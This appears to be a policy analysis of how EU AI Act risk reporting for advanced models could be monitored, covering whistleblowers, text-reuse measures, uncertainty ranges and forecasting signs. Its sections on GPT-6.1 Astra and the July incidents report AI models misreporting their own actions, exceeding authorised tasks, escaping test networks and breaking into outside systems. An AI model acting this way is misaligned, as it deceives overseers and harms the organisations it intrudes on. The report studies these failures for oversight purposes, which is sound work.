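### Employees, customers and the scientific panel

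A provider's employees already know what an embedded evaluator would have to discover. As enforcement began, the AI Office opened a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that they can write in any EU language through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for a dedicated channel a year earlier.

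Anonymity matters because the Code offers employees limited reassurance. It lists not retaliating against people who warn the authorities only as one example of what a healthy risk culture might include. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview an AI company's staff during investigations.

A whistleblower is most likely to help when a report is false or omits a damaging result. An engineer who knows that the model broke into 9 networks, and reads a draft that puts the number at 5, has something definite to report. Boilerplate is rarely false, so an employee who reads that "expert teams review our safeguards on a regular basis" may think the sentence useless but is unlikely to risk a career over it.

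Companies that build products on another firm's model can also complain to the Commission, under Article 89(2) of the AI Act, if they suspect the model's provider of breaking its duties, including the duty to assess systemic risk. They must explain their reasons and sign the complaint form. A small firm whose whole product depends on one provider may hesitate to accuse it openly.

These firms also lack the documents they would need to judge a report. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a signatory to the Code's transparency chapter must give them the information they need within 14 days of a request. The standard form covers matters such as the model's size, intended uses, training data and energy consumption, but not the systemic risk assessment. A customer may notice that the model helps with something dangerous, but can't compare this with what the provider told the AI Office.

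The general public is in an even weaker position. The AI Office's ordinary complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, so groups such as ECNL and Liberties can't use it to complain about a Model Report. They could still write to the Commission or publish their criticism, but they would first need to know what was in the report.

The AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts is the closest counterpart to the academics and advocacy groups who read the platform reports. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Article 91 allows it to ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Code requires signatories to consider relevant information from the panel when they list possible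 risks.

The panel could supply expertise that the Office's staff may lack, such as on biological risk. Its experts could also recognise boilerplate quickly if the Commission let them read several companies' reports together. But the panel has no automatic right to those reports, and its alerts concern dangerous models, so a badly written report on a model that seems safe may not justify one.

### A public list of safety decisions

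Martino Lena proposes a remedy that would depend less on access to secret documents. She wants the AI Office to maintain a public taxonomy, or organised list, of the points in a model's life where a provider has to make a judgement that science alone can't settle. The list could follow the Code's stages, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. The Office would leave the decisions to providers, who would say what they decided at each point and on what principle.

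One entry might cover how the provider treats refusals when it tests a model's capabilities. OpenAI would answer that it counts them as successes in its test of practical biological knowledge, and another company might answer that it leaves them out. A second entry might cover the size of the provider's safety margin. The imaginary provider would have to state that it subtracts 4 from its limit of 10 networks and explain why it did not subtract 1.

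Officials could compare the answers, see which positions were common and question any company that regularly departed from them. A missing answer would also be easy to spot. Martino Lena thinks the Office could draft a first version without waiting for providers, since all three of her examples came from public documents.

The proposal also avoids part of the dispute over confidentiality. A company can explain how it scores refusals, or who may approve an exception to its limits, without telling anyone how to make a virus or get past a filter. If the Office published the answers as well as the list, outsiders could check them, as ECNL checked Meta's reports, and look for text copied from other companies or from the year before.

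Providers could still fill the list with boilerplate such as "We determine safety margins through a rigorous, multidisciplinary process." Martino Lena does not want the Office to prescribe what an adequate justification looks like, so the Office would have no written standard for rejecting that answer. It would need to insist that companies at least state what they decided, such as a margin of 4, before asking why. A reader could then distinguish a company that had made a choice from one that had only described how it makes choices.

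## Signs that would show which outcome is emerging

If AI model reports repeat the failings of the platform reports, the signs should appear in the reports' text, in what companies do and in how the Commission responds. The table combines the complaints about platform reports with the Code's requirements. No author has proposed the whole list, and the last column is an interpretation for the end of 2026.

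| Sign | If reports become boilerplate | If they do not | Who can see it | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused wording | Text stays the same while models and tests change | Text changes where the model or test has changed | AI Office; the public only in system cards and published Frameworks | No public figures for Model Reports |
| Numbers with stated uncertainty | Single scores, or words such as "moderate" | Scores with ranges and scoring rules | As above | Mixed in system cards, weakest on fundamental rights |
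| Named negative findings | None, or trivial ones | Failures that bear on a decision | As above | Encouraging in Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards |
| Criteria fixed before testing | No limits, or limits that move after a result | Dated limits that apply to later results | AI Office; the public where a company publishes its limits | Mixed |
| A release delayed, restricted or cancelled | Every model passes on schedule | Some models fail a written limit | The public sees the decision but rarely the full reason | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, link to EU duties unknown |
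| A risk rating that rises | Ratings stay put or fall | Ratings rise after bad news | The public, if the company publishes ratings | One clear case, at Anthropic |
| A report corrected after an incident | No change, or a general promise | New scenarios, tests or safeguards | AI Office | Office has asked; answers not public |
| Reports sent back | Office accepts whatever arrives | Office returns weak reports with specific questions | AI Office and the provider | No confirmed case |
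| Guidance on quality | None, or only on procedure | Examples of adequate evidence and limits | Everyone | Useful, but mostly on procedure and evaluators |
| Finding of inadequacy or corrective order | None, although reports are weak | Commission names the defect and requires a remedy | Everyone, if the Commission announces it | None announced |
| Fine | Only for missing or late paperwork | For an inadequate assessment | Everyone, if the Commission announces it | None announced |

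The signs in the text bear on whether reports are informative, and those in conduct on whether the procedure changes decisions.

### Measuring reused text

Accounting researchers have measured boilerplate in company disclosures for years. In the study of American annual reports described earlier, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence looked for eight-word phrases repeated from a company's previous report and four-word phrases shared between companies.

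As an example of the four-word method, suppose a provider writes in one Model Report, "Our testers switched off the safeguards, and the model broke into 9 of 40 networks." In the report on its next model, it writes the same sentence with 14 in place of 9. Each sentence has 15 words and therefore 12 overlapping four-word phrases, starting with "our testers switched off" and "testers switched off the". The changed number appears in four of them and the other eight are identical, so the reuse rate is 8 out of 12, or 67%.

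That is a high rate for a sentence that reports important news. Suppose another provider writes, "We maintain robust safeguards against cyber misuse and review them regularly", and a year later, "Strong protections help us prevent cyber attacks, and our experts reassess them often." The two sentences share no four-word phrase, so the reuse rate is zero, although neither contains a finding. The measure detects copying, so a company can defeat it by having a language model reword last year's text.

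Counting specific details helps to separate the two cases. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu used software to count details such as names, dates and amounts in American companies' risk sections, relative to the sections' length. Investors reacted more strongly to more specific sections. The first provider's sentences each contain two numbers, while the second provider's contain none.

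Reusing text is harmless where the method has not changed. If a provider runs the same test on two models, identical descriptions make the results easier to compare. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared American companies' reports with their earlier ones and found that the companies that changed their wording went on to have worse share returns. Repetition often meant that little had gone wrong, so it is not a fault in itself. Text that stays the same while the product changes is suspicious. What To Fix found such text in the platforms' assessments of their payment features.

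Comparing AI providers is harder than comparing American companies because there are so few AI providers. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, but notes that its safety chapter matters only to the few providers with the most advanced models. If eight of ten reports share a phrase, the phrase may come from the Code, so anyone comparing reports should first remove the Code's wording. The AI Office could run the calculation on full Model Reports and publish the percentages without publishing the reports.

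### Numbers and limits

A test result reported without an uncertainty range can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose the imaginary provider's next model breaks into 5 of the 40 test networks, one below the limit of 6, and the provider releases it. If the 40 are a fair sample of the networks attackers would face, a standard 95% interval puts the model's true success rate between about 5% and 26%, or between 2 and 10 networks out of 40.

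The provider's Framework rules out general release above 10, so chance alone could use up the safety margin of 4 and leave no room for other uncertainties. The statement "The model broke into 5 networks, below our limit of 6" would be specific and true, but an official would learn more from the range.

An official can largely establish whether a provider fixed its limit before the test by checking the dates in the Framework's record of changes. But a limit set in advance can still be useless. If the provider had set it at 39 networks out of 40, hardly any model would ever fail.

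### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the new model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

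Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model improved in other respects, writing better, handling complex jobs alone and giving up less easily. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persisting when a task gets hard and respecting boundaries, and said this model "didn't quite meet the bar".

This is strong evidence that test results can stop a release, but much weaker evidence that the EU's reporting duty stopped this one, because the press accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI's own standards and mention no European assessment. OpenAI had other reasons to hold back, including that a coding assistant that misreports its own work is a poor product in any country. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the decision followed a run of disclosures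 about agents entering government websites and other systems. Digital Trends adds that a US Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents and that Florida's attorney general was suing the company.

The law may still have contributed. Loss of control is one of the Code's four risks, and a model that exceeds its authorisation is relevant to it, so the same tests could have supported a Model Report. The AI Office could check whether the Framework that OpenAI had filed contains a limit on such behaviour dated before the tests. If it does, and the model exceeded that limit, the reporting duty at least led OpenAI to record the rule it applied, though OpenAI might have applied the rule without the law.

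The Code ties the Model Report to a model's launch, so a cancelled model may never have one. The AI Office's files could then cover only models that passed their risk assessments, even for a company that often decides not to launch a model.

Digital Trends reports that OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model for future GPT-6 models and is studying what caused the problems. The Model Report for the first of those models should therefore describe the earlier failure, its cause and the results of repeat tests. Leaving out the failure would be a much clearer sign of boilerplate than any reused phrase.

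### Whether the assessments had foreseen the July incidents

More than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, ECO recounts. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Constantin. Such incidents test a risk assessment much as Romania's election tested TikTok's.

Soares reports that experts saw the OpenAI case as an example of two dangers policymakers had long identified, loss of control and cyber-attacks. The Code names both, so a signatory's report would mention them even if little thought went into it.

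A more demanding test is whether the company had described the risk of a model leaving its test environment and reaching someone else's systems, and had checked that the environment would contain it. An AI provider could have listed loss of control as a risk while wrongly assuming that a model could not get out of its test networks, much as TikTok listed coordinated accounts without showing that it could detect them.

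An omission looks worse in hindsight, since no assessment can list every accident, but there had been at least one earlier case. Cornelißen lists an attack in May by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a site that hosts software packages. Researchers made it public only in September. If OpenAI knew of the attack before July, its assessment should have covered something similar. If it did not know, its monitoring failed, and the Code covers monitoring too.

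Anthropic later raised its misalignment rating because of such incidents, so its earlier assessment probably gave them too little weight. The increase is also a good sign, because a company that only wanted to appear compliant could have left the rating unchanged.

In its November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI Office asked, among other things, what the companies had changed in their risk assessments, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel contributed to the questions.

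An answer such as "We have strengthened our containment procedures" would be boilerplate. A better one might admit a mistaken assumption and give a result that the Office could verify, as in this invented example: "Our June assessment assumed that the test network had no outside connection. We now probe for one before every cyber evaluation, and the first 12 checks found two."

### Signs from the supervisor

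AI providers have received more early guidance than the first platforms, which had guidelines only on elections. By the end of October 2026, that guidance included the study on responsibility for risk and reports on monitoring and outside evaluators.

Digital Magazin says that at a July meeting of the Code's signatories, the Office described how monitoring a model's actual use can inform the assessment of its risks. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* says such information could complement evaluations made before release. A Model Report that still relied only on launch tests a year later would therefore be a bad sign, at least for a widely used model.

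The work on evaluators concerns quality more directly. In July the Office presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the proposal received positive feedback but raised concerns, and that the Office may change its views as the field develops. If the Office keeps this system, a provider will find it harder to satisfy the Code with a friendly evaluator, though the system would not specify how large a safety margin should be.

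Formal action would be easier to interpret than guidance. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces a regulation, in force since 10 August, that sets out how the Commission evaluates a model and opens and closes proceedings that may end in a fine. The provider can respond in writing to preliminary findings. A preliminary finding that a Model Report relied on general statements would be equivalent to the one against Temu.

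The reason for a fine matters more than its size. Cornelißen notes that the Commission can fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, as well as for breaching its main duties. A large fine for withholding documents would show that the Commission was willing to punish a company but reveal little about whether officials could recognise a weak risk assessment.

The Commission may soon have its own results to compare with the companies'. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying the German outlet Heise, reports that the Commission is building secure environments for testing advanced models. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. If ENISA found a dangerous ability that a Model Report omitted, the omission would be a far stronger warning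 sign than the report's style. If ENISA's results matched the company's, that would suggest the company had measured the ability correctly, but not that the limit it applied was appropriate.

### When more evidence will arrive

Some of the evidence will arrive on known dates.

| When | What happens | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2027 | Six months of enforcement end | Whether the Commission has opened formal proceedings |
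| About March 2027 | Six-monthly updates fall due for top models released in September 2026, unless an exemption applies | New findings, or the first report with a new date |
| During 2027 | Signatories review their Frameworks, as they must each year | Limits that moved, and failures the company recorded |
| During 2027 | Regulators publish their next yearly overview of platform risks | Whether platforms answered earlier criticism |
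| 2 August 2027 | Models on the market before August 2025 must comply | Real test results for old models, or quiet withdrawals |
| Probably the first half of 2028 | OpenAI's first DSA risk report on ChatGPT becomes public | Whether it is vaguer than OpenAI's system cards |
| 2 August 2028 | The Commission must evaluate the AI Office under Article 112 of the AI Act | Whether it finds the Office's powers and resources sufficient |

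The ChatGPT date is an estimate. It assumes that OpenAI will publish about 19 months after designation, as the first platforms did.

The August 2027 deadline may produce less evidence than expected. At the pace of releases in 2026, most customers will have abandoned models more than two years old, and a provider can withdraw such a model instead of documenting it. The March updates could be more useful, because they would give the Office two reports on the same model within months.

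The AI Act sets no date for reviewing the Code, but Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews as appropriate, particularly as new standards emerge. It would be a hopeful sign if a revised Code included provisions for ranges around scores or a common format for results, and a bad sign if it dropped the provision for random samples.

The public may also gain access to some evaluation results. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* reports that seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed an agreement in November under which non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The French presidency, which organised the agreement, gave no timetable and mentioned no penalties.

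### How far one sign should move a forecast

Suppose a reader initially gives a 50% chance that AI reports will repeat the platforms' failings. Suppose also that in March 2027 the AI Office reveals that a provider's updated Model Report copied the old one although the model had changed. The reader thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if the failings recur and a 20% chance if they do not.

Out of 200 such futures, the failings recur in 100. The copying occurs in 60 of those and in 20 of the other 100. A reader who sees the copying is therefore in one of 80 futures, and the failings recur in 60 of them, so the probability of repetition rises from 50% to 75%. Any sign that is three times as likely under repetition likewise turns odds of 1 to 1 into odds of 3 to 1.

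If the reader checked and found no copying, the probability would fall to 33%, since copying is absent from 40 futures of the first kind and 80 of the second. This inference is valid only if the reader would have seen any copying that occurred. A lack of news about rejected Model Reports is weak evidence because the Office could send a report back without announcing it.

A second sign that is also three times as likely under repetition would raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, if it were independent of the first, but often it isn't. A hurried team that copies last year's text will probably also leave out the ranges and unfavourable results. Once the reader knows about the copying, the missing ranges might be only 1.2 times as likely under repetition as otherwise, which would raise the probability from 75% to 78%.

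News reports can also seem to corroborate each other when they share a source. The three press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra all draw on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, so together they are little more than one piece of evidence.

Signs that a company can easily produce are weak evidence of which outcome is emerging. Any provider can reword its text, report a score to two decimal places, admit to a harmless flaw or claim that a late product was delayed for safety. The Commission can also appear to be enforcing the rules by publishing procedural guidance or fining a minor provider for a missed deadline. Random samples, an outside evaluator's attached report and the Commission's own test results are stronger evidence because they are harder to fake.

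Cancelling a finished model is expensive, so a company is unlikely to do it for show, but the decision can have many causes. A reader might judge that a decision like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra had a 20% chance of happening if the failings recur and a 30% chance if they don't. Learning of the decision would then lower that reader's estimate of the chance that the failings recur from 50% to 40%.

Some signs also support one forecast while weakening another. If the Commission found a Model Report inadequate, that would support the prediction that providers write poor reports. It would also weaken the prediction that their reports never improve, because the provider would have to write its next report for a supervisor that had rejected the last one.
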